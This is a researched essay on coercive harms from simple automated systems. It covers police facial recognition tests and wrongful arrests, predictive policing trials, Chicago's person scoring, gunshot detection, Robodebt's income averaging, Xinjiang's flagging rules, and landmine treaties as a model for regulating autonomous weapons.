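Live face matching scans everyone who walks past a camera and alerts officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that a 2023 National Physical Laboratory test for the London and South Wales police forces found that lower match settings produced more false positives for Black people than for Asian or white people. The laboratory's newest test, *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), covers Corsight's software.

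The testers reused video from five police deployments in London in 2022. The same 401 volunteers had walked past the cameras in the crowd, up to ten times each. At a match setting of 55, which some forces use, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers who were on the watchlist. It gave a false alert for about one in 5,700 passers-by who were not on the watchlist when the list held 18,000 images, and for about one in 57,000 when it held 1,800.

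Both false positive rates are estimates. The testers used a watchlist of 180,000 images, with which only three volunteers set off a false alert, and scaled the result down in proportion. They found no statistically significant difference between groups at 55, but three people are too few to reveal anything but a very large difference. At 50, there were more errors and the differences were significant, and the testers judged the system inequitable with the 18,000-image watchlist.

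The test conditions were also fairly favorable. The days were sunny, and the testers asked volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Even so, the recognition rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus.

### Wanted people in a crowd

Even with a false positive rate of one in 5,700, many of a system's alerts can be wrong, because hardly anyone in a crowd is on a watchlist. Suppose police scan 100,000 faces and 20 of them belong to people on the 18,000-image list. The system recognises 89% of the 20, or about 18. It also gives a false alert for one in 5,700 of the other 99,980, which is again about 18, so about half of its alerts are wrong.

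The table varies the error rate and the number of faces. The limit of one in 1,000 comes from guidance by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales.

| | Faces scanned | On the watchlist | False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 100,000 | 20 | 1 in 5,700 | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| Guidance limit | 100,000 | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 18 | 100 | 85% |
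| Ten times better | 100,000 | 20 | 1 in 57,000 | 18 | 2 | 9% |
| Ten times better, ten times the use | 1,000,000 | 200 | 1 in 57,000 | 178 | 18 | 9% |
| Same, but in places with few wanted people | 1,000,000 | 20 | 1 in 57,000 | 18 | 18 | 50% |

If the system becomes ten times as accurate and the police use it ten times as much, the number of people wrongly flagged returns to 18. The police may consider this worthwhile if they also find 178 wanted people, but much less so if they have spread the cameras to places where wanted people seldom go.

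A large expansion is plausible. The home secretary planned to increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*.

A shorter watchlist also reduces the number of false alerts, but not necessarily the proportion of alerts that are false. With a list of 1,800, the original crowd would set off about two false alerts. But if the police shortened the list at random, only two of the 20 wanted people would remain on it, so about half of the alerts would again be false. It would be better to remove people who are unlikely to be nearby.

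An alert does not have to lead to a stop, because an officer can compare the two pictures first. The harm from a false alert depends on how carefully officers compare them and how they approach the person.

### The Essex trials

Field results from Essex, which uses the Corsight software, were worse than the laboratory's in some respects and better in others. University of Cambridge researchers recruited nearly 200 people to walk past the cameras during a police deployment. Vibe 107.6 reports that the system correctly identified only about half of those on the watchlist, compared with 89% in the National Physical Laboratory's test.

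The Cambridge researchers also found that the software was better at recognising Black people than other groups, and Essex Police paused its use. In *LFR understanding the results* (2026), the force emphasises that neither study found disproportionate false identification, and it treats both as finding that the software recognised Black men most often. The National Physical Laboratory measured recognition rates of 94% for Black men and 86% for white men, but did not consider the difference statistically significant.

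Such a difference could be unfair even if every match were correct. If 100 Black men and 100 white men on a watchlist passed the cameras, at those rates the system would identify 94 of the Black men and 86 of the white men. The other 14 white men would be just as wanted but less likely to face arrest. Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, quoted in Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, called the episode a "fiasco" from which other forces should learn.

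Essex Police resumed live facial recognition deployments after updating the software and revising its procedures. Over 22 deployments, the cameras scanned more than 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, which led to 143 interventions and 57 arrests (ID Tech Wire, *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation*, 2026). Police reported no false positives (Biometric Update, *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*).

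That is better than the laboratory's figures would predict. At one false alert in 57,000, officers should have seen about six. The update may have improved the software, or the watchlist may have been shorter than 1,800. The street count may also be too low, because it depends on officers recognising and recording each mistake, whereas the laboratory testers knew who each volunteer was.

Correct matches can also affect people whom police do not arrest. At least 86 of the 143 interventions ended without an arrest. Some of these may have been useful, for example to check that a person was obeying a court order, but in each one an officer approached someone because of an alert.

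Sky News' *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* (2026) reports that live facial recognition cameras helped London police arrest more than 1,300 people suspected of serious crimes, including rape and domestic abuse, between January 2024 and September 2025. This suggests a substantial benefit, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of these people police would have caught anyway. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) quotes figures from The Guardian showing that Essex police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, or about one for every 19,000 faces. Neither force's totals measure whether people stayed away because of the cameras, which police first used at a protest in May 2026.

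### Randomised trials of crime prediction

Trials of place-based prediction have used stronger designs. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), by Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood of RAND, evaluates one in Shreveport, Louisiana. Over seven months in 2012, three randomly chosen police districts used a statistical model to decide where to patrol against property crime, while three others used conventional maps of recent crimes.

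The researchers found no statistically significant difference in property crime. With only three districts in each group, they could have missed a modest benefit, and some commanders followed the plan more closely than others. The trial is therefore weak evidence that prediction fails, but it also gave the department no good evidence that prediction works. Officers in the predicted areas stopped people for minor offences and checked their names for criminal records, but the main outcome was the number of crimes, not the number of people stopped.

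PredPol's developers reported a better result in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015). In three divisions of the Los Angeles police, officers received squares chosen by the software on some days and by a human crime analyst on others, with the days assigned at random. The software's squares contained about twice as many of the crimes that followed as the analyst's did.

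The researchers then compared crime levels with the time officers spent in the squares. They estimated that, at the average level of patrolling, using the software prevented 4.3 crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had about 58, a reduction of 7.4%. Patrols in the analysts' squares had no statistically significant effect.

This trial is the best evidence that the software had a benefit, and the daily randomisation makes it much more convincing than a comparison of one year with the next. It warrants some caution because two of the researchers had founded PredPol, and because the estimate of prevented crime depended on patrol time, which officers partly controlled, as well as on the random choice of map.

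*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined arrests in the Los Angeles trial. It found no significant difference in the racial and ethnic make-up of people arrested on treatment and control days. Arrests were more common in the squares the software selected, but not after adjustment for the higher level of crime there.

This was an unusual and useful attempt to measure coercion, but the trial compared software with analysts, not with ordinary patrols. If both sent officers disproportionately to the same neighbourhoods, residents there could have faced more arrests on every day of the trial without any difference between software days and analyst days. Arrest records also leave out people whom officers stopped, searched and let go. To count them, the department could have compared stop reports from the two sets of days. It could also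 have surveyed residents about whether they felt safer or more afraid.

### Scoring people in Chicago

Person scoring ranks individuals instead of places. Analysts choose an outcome, such as being shot, and search past records for facts that were more common among people it happened to. They give each fact a weight, add up the weights for every person in the database, and put the people with the highest totals on a list.

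The first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List, in 2013, used people's links to homicide victims through joint arrests. Later versions gave people scores of up to 500, based on facts such as their age at their latest arrest, how often they had been shot, and their arrests for violence or weapons. Police intended the list to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting, as either victims or attackers. Officers could therefore use the same score to offer someone protection or to treat them as a suspect.

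Even an accurate score would be little help in predicting what one person will do. Chicago has about 2.7 million residents and had roughly 400 homicides a year at the time, or about one for every 6,750 people. Someone with 50 times the average risk would still have less than a 1% chance of being killed in a given year.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the first version of the list in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016). They compared the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers also found no reduction in homicides across the city.

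Police might have used the list to find suspects after a shooting, which would explain the extra arrests. Alternatively, the people on the list may have been more dangerous in ways the researchers could not match for. The study cannot show which explanation is right because police did not choose the 426 people at random. Commanders had also received little guidance on how to use the list, so the result does not rule out a benefit from a programme that reliably offered jobs, counselling or protection.

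The list grew to nearly 400,000 people. In January 2020, two months after the police stopped using the list and a related risk model, the city's inspector general published a review of both. The review criticised unreliable scores, poor training and weak controls on who could see the data. It also warned that arrests could count against people even when they did not lead to convictions. A more capable model might have predicted shootings better, but officers would still have needed to know what to do with a high score, and the records would still have included those arrests.

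### Effects of gunshot detection

Studies of gunshot detection have found clearer benefits for collecting evidence than for preventing violence. *Impact of ShotSpotter Technology on Firearm Homicides and Arrests Among Large Metropolitan Counties* (Doucette et al., 2021) compared 68 US counties from 1999 to 2016, some of which had adopted the system, and found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. However, the sensors usually cover only part of a county, so county-wide averages could have hidden a local benefit.

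Piza and colleagues (2024) compared the area of Kansas City, Missouri, that had sensors with a weighted combination of similar places that did not. Police collected more shell casings and other ballistic evidence in the covered area, but the researchers did not find a reduction in shootings. The evidence may still be useful, since a casing can link several crimes to one gun.

Durham, North Carolina, began a one-year pilot of gunshot detection in December 2022, covering about three square miles. Duke University's Wilson Center for Science and Justice evaluated it using police and emergency-call records. Alerts brought officers to gunfire that nobody had reported, and officers arrived faster, but the evaluation found no clear effect on the number of people shot. A one-year pilot in a small area can't rule out a modest effect, because shootings are fairly rare and their number varies considerably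 from year to year.

A faster response could save lives even if it prevents no shootings. Goldenberg and colleagues (2019) found that gunshot patients in Camden, New Jersey, reached hospital sooner when the shooting had set off an alert, but did not establish that these patients were less likely to die.

Gunshot detection systems may make people with other emergencies wait longer. Topper and Ferrazares studied this in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, using ShotSpotter's gradual rollout across Chicago's police districts. After a district adopted the system, officers took about a minute longer to set out for the most urgent 911 calls and arrived nearly two minutes later. The probability of an arrest on those calls fell by about 9%. The researchers attribute the delay to the time officers spent answering alerts. Some of that delay would remain even with perfect sensors,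 because officers would still have to answer alerts for real gunfire.

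## Documented cases of coercion with simple systems

Court files, public inquiries and leaked police records give a better idea than averages from audits and trials of how badly one mistake can hurt someone. They document harms ranging from a night in a cell to mass detention. The software involved did little more than compare photographs, divide a number by 26 or apply a list of if-then rules.

### Wrongful arrests after face matches

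By June 2026, 15 people in the United States were publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested because police relied on a false face match, according to *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents some of them in court. At least one more case belongs on the ACLU's list, because the states it names do not include Kentucky. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a detective in Florence, Kentucky, over a mistaken arrest for cheque fraud.

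Some of these people were freed within a day, but others were held for months. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, where she had never been. According to Yu and Wessler of the ACLU, a bank investigator sent a picture of the fraudster to a national email list of police and private investigators, and someone on it ran the picture through a face-matching program and replied with Williams's name. Nobody told the police who had run the search or how, so a police rule on who may run searches would not have helped her.

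A North Carolina man spent three months in jail after a Florida sheriff's office relied on a false match. He lost his job, his home and custody of his children before prosecutors dropped the charges.

### The Robert Williams case

Robert Williams (no relation to Kimberlee Williams) was the first person in the United States publicly reported to have been wrongfully arrested because of a false facial recognition match. The fullest account is the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which presents his side of a lawsuit, though the police chief at the time accepted much of the criticism.

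1. In October 2018, somebody stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A security camera filmed the thief in poor light, wearing a hat and never looking at the camera.
2. A detective had a still from the video run through a face-matching search. The Michigan State Police, who ran it, found a possible match with the photograph on Williams's expired driving licence. The search did not return the photograph on his current one.
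3. Detective Donald Bussa put the current photograph in a lineup with five others. He arranged for a security consultant to view it, although she had not been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the same video. Police had already told her that the lead came from face matching. She picked Williams while looking at a still of the thief.
4. Bussa applied for an arrest warrant. He mentioned the match but not the expired licence, and he did not explain that the consultant had never seen the thief in person.
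5. A magistrate issued the warrant. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in a dirty, overcrowded cell.

During questioning, Williams said that he was not the man in the pictures. In an interview carried by KUOW, a public radio station, he recalled that a detective replied, "So I guess the computer got it wrong, too." By then Williams had spent a night in jail, and he left with the charge still pending.

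The lineup added little independent evidence to the program's match, because the program had selected Williams for his resemblance to the picture the consultant was using. A witness guessing at random among six photographs has a one-in-six chance of picking an innocent suspect, and the resemblance made Williams's chance of being picked higher. According to Yu and Wessler, lineups tainted in this way led to at least seven of the known wrongful arrests.

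A basic inquiry would have cleared Williams. He was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft. Police also believed that the same thief had robbed other shops, and they had a number plate from those thefts that had no link to Williams. The police chief, James Craig, called the investigation "clearly sloppy". The program produced a false match, but police are supposed to treat a match only as a lead. The detective's failures were more serious, and Detroit had no policy on face matching when he requested the search. The magistrate's review gave little protection because the application left out the facts that would have raised doubts.

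Even so, the program made a difference. King (2024), in *Expert Report of Dr. Michael C King*, written for Williams's lawyers, notes that the databases police search often hold millions of photographs. Without a search, Detroit's police would have had only a dark picture of a man in a hat and no apparent reason to suspect Williams, so they might have arrested somebody else or nobody. A detective looking through local mugshots could also have picked the wrong man, but would have been unlikely to pick Robert Dillon, whom Florida police arrested for a crime committed more than 300 miles from his home.

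In Dillon's case, police also had evidence from another simple system. They had searched licence-plate records and found no sign of his car near the scene, but according to his lawsuit they did not tell the court. Biometric Update reports that police point to two witnesses who picked his photograph from a lineup, but they too may have picked him because he resembled the offender.

### Detroit's settlement

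Detroit agreed in June 2024 to pay Williams $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). More importantly, police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a lineup (ACLU, *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*). They need independent evidence before they hold such a lineup. The city also promised training and an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used face matching to get an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

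The rule on lineups filled a gap in an earlier policy. Since 2019, Detroit had treated a match as a lead that could never be the sole basis for an arrest. That policy did not protect Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police arrested her for a carjacking in February 2023. Police had followed the match with a lineup, so the match was formally not the only evidence. A judge found her arrest and her 10 hours in jail "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed her lawsuit against the officer, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

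Detroit police ran about 100 face-matching searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to the local news outlet BridgeDetroit. Only one of the nine produced a lead. The department attributes the fall to the stricter rules, which suggests that a rule about evidence can change police behaviour without any change to the software. The rules' effect on crime-solving is unknown because the department does not record how many searches lead to an arrest or conviction. The Michigan State Police argue that a complete ban on face matching would slow investigations and put the public at greater risk. Detroit has finished its audit of past warrants, but the department could not immediately supply a summary of the findings when BridgeDetroit asked for one in 2026.

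### Robodebt's arithmetic

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, needed no machine learning. It compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their yearly income in tax records. Where it lacked details of when they had earned the money, it spread the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights. But these benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so someone who works for half the year can be entitled to the full benefit while unemployed for the other half, whatever they earned before.

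In the invented example below, a woman earns A$20,800 in six months and then loses her job. The full benefit is A$550 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$1,600 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$800 | A$800 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$550 |
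| Benefit due on averaged income | No claim made | A$200 |
| Alleged overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$350 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the calculation produces a debt of 13 × A$350 = A$4,550. In general, for someone who has reported correctly, the alleged debt is

D = Σ [B(xₜ) − B(Y/26)]

where the sum runs over the fortnights on benefit, xₜ is the income in fortnight t, Y is the yearly income, and B(x) is the benefit due at income x. The sum should be zero. It reliably is zero for people with steady earnings, but casual workers, students and people between jobs often have uneven ones.

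The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Not all of them paid, but The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. In 2020, the government zeroed every debt based on averaging and settled a class action for A$1.2 billion, which included refunds, cancelled debts and compensation. In 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

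The scheme also caused harm beyond the money. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that some recipients could not answer the letters because of disability or distress. The government passed some debts to private collectors, who had an incentive to mention its enforcement powers. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* links the scheme to a number of suicides.

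### The royal commission's findings

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she described averaging without other evidence as "patently unreliable". She was more startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public, including how little interest officials had taken in whether it was legal.

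The software did what officials had designed it to do, but averaging was unlawful under existing law from the start. Members of an administrative tribunal repeatedly struck down debts based on averaging, but each ruling settled one person's case and the department carried on with the rest. Oversight bodies looked into the scheme but did not stop it, and the commission criticised both the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office and the information commissioner's. Markers on the files of vulnerable people, which should have exempted them or brought them extra help, often lapsed. The practice ended only after a Federal Court case in 2019.

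Automation mainly increased the number of reviews. Field notes in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* that the welfare agency had used algorithms before. Staff had also matched benefit claims with tax records for years, but they usually investigated a mismatch before alleging a debt, which limited the agency to about 20,000 reviews a year. A Senate committee found in 2017 that the agency was starting as many as 20,000 a week. It did this by dropping the investigation, which was the step most likely to reveal that there was no debt, and asking recipients to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier.

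### Xinjiang's flagging rules

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is a police data system in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most Uyghurs live. Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officers used with the system and reverse engineered it with help from Cure53, a German security firm. The organization published its analysis in 2019 as *China's Algorithms of Repression*.

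Officers used the app to record details about residents, from their height to the colour of their car, and to report anything they found suspicious. The app also sent officers to investigate people whom the central system had flagged. Many of the rules that Human Rights Watch could reconstruct were simple conditional statements:

- If the person driving a car is not its registered owner, investigate the driver.
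- If a phone is in use by someone other than its registered owner, find out why.
- If a household uses an unusual amount of electricity, visit and ask for an explanation.
- If someone has been abroad for too long, question the family.

Officers also looked for 51 internet tools on people's phones, including WhatsApp and software for getting around censorship. They had instructions to watch 36 types of people, including those who rarely used their front door and those who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Most of these rules were simple enough for a clerk to apply with a spreadsheet.

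The system as a whole was large and expensive. Some of its data came from face-matching cameras and number-plate readers, and the government paid for checkpoints, a large police force and repeated home visits. Human Rights Watch examined the app but not the central system, which may have used more complicated methods. The evidence supports the conclusion that very basic rules were enough to mark people as suspects.

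According to internal police bulletins that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019 as part of the China Cables, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials detained about two-thirds of them, sending 15,683 to "education and training", the government's term for the internment camps, and placing another 706 in criminal detention.

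Another bulletin concerned Zapya, a file-sharing app with more than 1.8 million users in the region. Officials picked out about 40,000 users and told police to investigate them one by one and to send anyone they could not clear of suspicion to "training". As with Robodebt, people under suspicion had to clear themselves, but here those who failed were detained without trial.

In 2020, Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, and concluded that the system had flagged the vast majority of them for lawful, non-violent behaviour. One woman's file listed "links to sensitive countries" as the reason for her detention. She had received four calls from her sister's foreign phone number.

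China's government denies that it detained people arbitrarily. It describes the camps as vocational centres set up to prevent terrorism, and its embassy in London called the leaked documents fabricated. But experts consulted by the journalists judged the documents authentic, and former detainees have given similar accounts. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

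Officers followed the flags because their superiors wanted large numbers of people detained, and there was no independent court to stop them. It would therefore be misleading to call this the failure of a safeguard. The woman with the four calls had really received them, and more accurate cameras or better-trained officers would have helped the authorities find the same people sooner.

### What cases and databases leave out

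Cases like these become public through lawsuits, leaks and newspaper investigations. Nobody knows how many never do.

Counts of wrongful arrests differ between sources. The Federation of American Scientists gave a figure of at least nine in March 2026, and the ACLU counted 15 three months later. One record in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, names seven people, including Jason Vernau, who is not on Yu and Wessler's list. The database counts that record as a single incident, so its number of incidents is not the number of victims. OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025), an AI-generated entry in another tracker, is based on a Washington Post report of eight arrests. Two databases can therefore contain the same cases without either confirming the other.

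Many victims may never learn that police used face matching software. Miami's police ran about 2,500 searches that led to at least 186 arrests, and fewer than 7% of the defendants were told, according to the AI Incident Database. As an illustration only, if 7% of wrongly arrested people nationwide learned of the match and all of them went public, the 15 known cases would imply about 214 in total. Innocent people have more reason than most to find out why police arrested them, which would lower the true figure, but some who find out never tell a reporter, which would raise it. Police can also hide the software's use deliberately. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a brief supporting the defendant, accuses a detective of removing every mention of face matching from his sworn application for a search warrant.

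Even a complete count of wrongful arrests would not show how often searches lead to them. Fifteen would be alarming if police had run 10,000 searches, but if they had run 10 million, the rate might compare well with that of other ways of finding suspects. Detroit ran 115 searches in 2020 and about 100 in 2023. If it averaged 100 a year from 2017 to 2023, its three known wrongful arrests amount to roughly one in every 230 searches. No other city has published enough data to show whether that rate is typical.

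The databases also lack a comparison group. Police made wrongful arrests long before they had face-matching software. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, found that mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to well over half of the US convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. To measure what face matching adds, a researcher would need to compare similar investigations with and without a search, counting both the guilty people identified and the innocent people arrested. Police dispute the cause even in individual cases. Biometric Update reports that a New York police spokesman denied that his force had made any false arrests based on face matches.

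### Institution or software

Many people who study these cases blame the institution more than the software. The Federation of American Scientists considers errors like the wrongful arrests "as much human as machine". Officials could have calculated Robodebt's averages by hand, and mass repression does not require computers. In 1937 and 1938, the Soviet secret police arrested about 1.5 million people using quotas, informers and paper files. On this view, taking away the software would prevent little of the harm if the detectives, ministers or camp officials kept the same aims.

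Cheap automation changes how many people an institution can reach. In the formula for expected harm, n × p × s, an institution's aims may determine how severe each action is (s), but the cost of selecting and processing people limits how many it exposes (n). If an interview takes an hour and an officer works 2,000 hours a year, interviewing all 1.8 million Zapya users would take 900 officers a year, while interviewing the 40,000 selected would take 20. Xinjiang had enough officers to do a great deal by hand, so the software may have affected who went to the camps more than how many did.

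The reply is strongest for Robodebt. At the old pace of 20,000 reviews a year, staff would have reviewed about 87,000 cases while the scheme ran and caught many of the errors. The automated scheme raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Ministers wanted the savings and officials ignored the law, but without automation they would have needed many more staff to send as many false demands, and some of those staff would have asked for payslips.

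## How mines were regulated, and with what effect

A mine needs even fewer people to operate it than Robodebt did. It can maim someone 20 years after a soldier buries it, without anyone choosing the victim. Governments have restricted such devices since 1907 without measuring their capability, so the mine treaties are the closest thing to a test of the remedy claim. States that joined them destroyed tens of millions of mines, but it is much harder to establish how many people this saved.

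### A pressure plate as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, considers victim-activated mines "rudimentary autonomous weapons". Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, a sensor measures something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement or weight, and the weapon fires if the reading fits a general description of the target, called a target profile.

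A simple anti-personnel mine has all of these parts. The sensor is a plate resting on a spring, the target profile is any pressure above a certain level, and the force is an explosive charge that goes off when the plate gives way. If the plate gives way at 10 kilograms, the profile fits a soldier, a farmer, a goat and many toddlers, and no adjustment to the spring would make the mine go off under soldiers but not farmers.

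This definition depends on human choice, not on artificial intelligence. A mine that a soldier fires by remote control falls outside it, because the soldier chooses when to fire and can see who is there.

The ICRC wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons, and comparing these weapons to mines helps its case because most states have already banned one kind of mine. Whether the current talks on autonomous weapons should cover mines is disputed, but the comparison of how the devices work is sound either way. The ICRC also points out that armies mostly use other autonomous weapons against objects such as incoming missiles, with an operator watching and civilians kept away, while they have used mines with far less restraint.

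### Limits on mines at sea and on land

The first rules on mines covered those laid at sea. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, and many of the mines drifted away. China, which had been neutral, told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that the mines had killed 500 to 600 of its civilians.

The conference adopted a convention on these mines. A drifting mine had to become harmless within an hour of the navy losing control of it, and an anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose. Navies also had to take precautions to protect peaceful shipping, and could not mine an enemy's coast solely to stop merchant ships. The rules applied to any mine that went off on contact, but a navy could satisfy several of them with better engineering.

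Land mines had no treaty of their own until 1980, when states agreed a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It covered any munition placed on or near the ground and set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. In towns away from the fighting, an army could lay mines only close to a military target or with protection for civilians, such as fences or warning signs. If it scattered mines from aircraft or artillery, it had to record where they fell or fit each one with a neutralising mechanism. But the protocol applied mainly to wars between states, and many victims were in countries fighting civil wars, such as Angola.

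States soon judged the 1980 rules too weak, as the ICRC recounts, and amended them in 1996. The amended protocol extends to civil wars and sets three technical standards for anti-personnel mines:

- **Detectability:** a mine must give a metal detector a signal at least as strong as that from 8 grams of iron. Some plastic mines had contained almost no metal.
- **Self-destruction:** no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
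- **Self-deactivation:** with a back-up such as a battery that runs down, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

The detectability standard applies to all anti-personnel mines. The timing standards apply to every anti-personnel mine that an army scatters from a distance, but an army laying mines by hand can ignore them if it marks, fences and monitors the minefield. States could delay meeting the technical standards for up to nine years.

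Suppose an army scatters 10,000 mines that just meet the standards. After 30 days, 1,000 remain unexploded. After 120 days, ten of those still work, but a farmer cannot tell which ten, and a clearance team has to treat all 1,000 as live.

### The 1997 ban

A large majority of states decided that these limits were not enough for anti-personnel mines. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines "under any circumstances". A new member has four years to destroy its stockpile and ten years to clear its minefields, though it can ask for more time to clear them.

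The ban covers any mine designed to explode from a person's presence, proximity or contact, regardless of who made it, what it cost or how good its electronics are. *Landmine Monitor 2024* (2024), an annual survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), applies the same definition to improvised mines, which armed groups often make at home.

During the final negotiations in Oslo, the United States asked for a technical exemption to keep the self-destructing anti-personnel mines that it packed with anti-tank mines to protect them from enemy soldiers. It also wanted an exception for the Korean peninsula. The other delegations refused, and the United States did not sign the treaty.

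Anti-vehicle mines remain legal. Most need more than 100 kilograms to set them off, so a pedestrian can usually walk over one safely, but a school bus would detonate it. The 1996 protocol restricts them more loosely than anti-personnel mines. An army scattering them has to fit a self-destruct or similar mechanism only as far as is feasible. ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) attributes 157 deaths and injuries in 2024 to anti-vehicle mines. That is a small share of the total, but it shows that a function-based rule can leave civilians in vehicles less protected than those on foot, even though they are no more legitimate as targets.

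According to the ICRC, states have often protected people more strongly than objects. They have banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, for example, but still allow lasers for use against equipment.

### Cluster munitions and the exemption for better sensors

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and releases smaller explosives over a wide area. Those that fail to explode can lie on the ground for years and injure people much as mines do.

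The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans most of these weapons, but it has the kind of technical exemption that the mine negotiators had refused. A weapon escapes the ban if it meets all of the following conditions:

1. It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
3. Each can detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
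5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans crude bomblets that explode on impact but permits some artillery shells that release two sensor-fused submunitions. These descend slowly while their sensors scan the ground for an armoured vehicle to attack. The ICRC counts such munitions as autonomous weapons.

The table sets out what brings a weapon under each agreement and which technical features relax the rules.

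| Agreement | What brings a weapon under it | Technical features that relax the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1907 Hague convention | A mine at sea that explodes on contact | Becoming harmless when it drifts free |
| 1980 protocol | A mine that a person or vehicle sets off | A neutralising mechanism, for scattered mines |
| 1996 amended protocol | The same, now in civil wars too | Self-destruction and self-deactivation |
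| 1997 Mine Ban Treaty | A mine designed for a person to set off | None |
| 2008 cluster convention | A weapon that releases explosive submunitions | Few, heavy submunitions that each find a single target and can disable themselves |

Four of the five agreements treat more sophisticated weapons more leniently, while a frontier threshold treats more capable models more strictly. The difference is understandable because the two kinds of rule measure different things. A timer or a better sensor is supposed to reduce the number of people a weapon hurts by mistake, whereas a model's skill at finding software flaws increases what a criminal could do with it. A rule for police software could follow the weapons treaties and be more lenient towards software with features that prevent errors, such as a high match setting.

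### The American case for mines that switch themselves off

The United States has generally preferred to limit how long a mine stays live. A policy that President George W. Bush announced in 2004 required American forces to stop using persistent mines, which have no timer, after 2010. It covered persistent anti-vehicle mines too, so in that respect it was stricter than the Mine Ban Treaty. Barack Obama limited American use of anti-personnel mines of any kind to Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022.

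The case for this approach is better than campaigners usually allow. Compare a persistent mine that stays live for 20 years, or 7,300 days, with one that meets the 1996 standards. At worst, 90% of the second kind last 30 days, 9.9% last 120 days and 0.1% last the full 20 years, so the average is

0.9 × 30 + 0.099 × 120 + 0.001 × 7,300 ≈ 46 days.

If a mine is equally dangerous on every day it lasts, a persistent mine is about 160 times as dangerous over its life as a modern one. An army would have to lay about 160 modern mines to do the same harm as one persistent mine.

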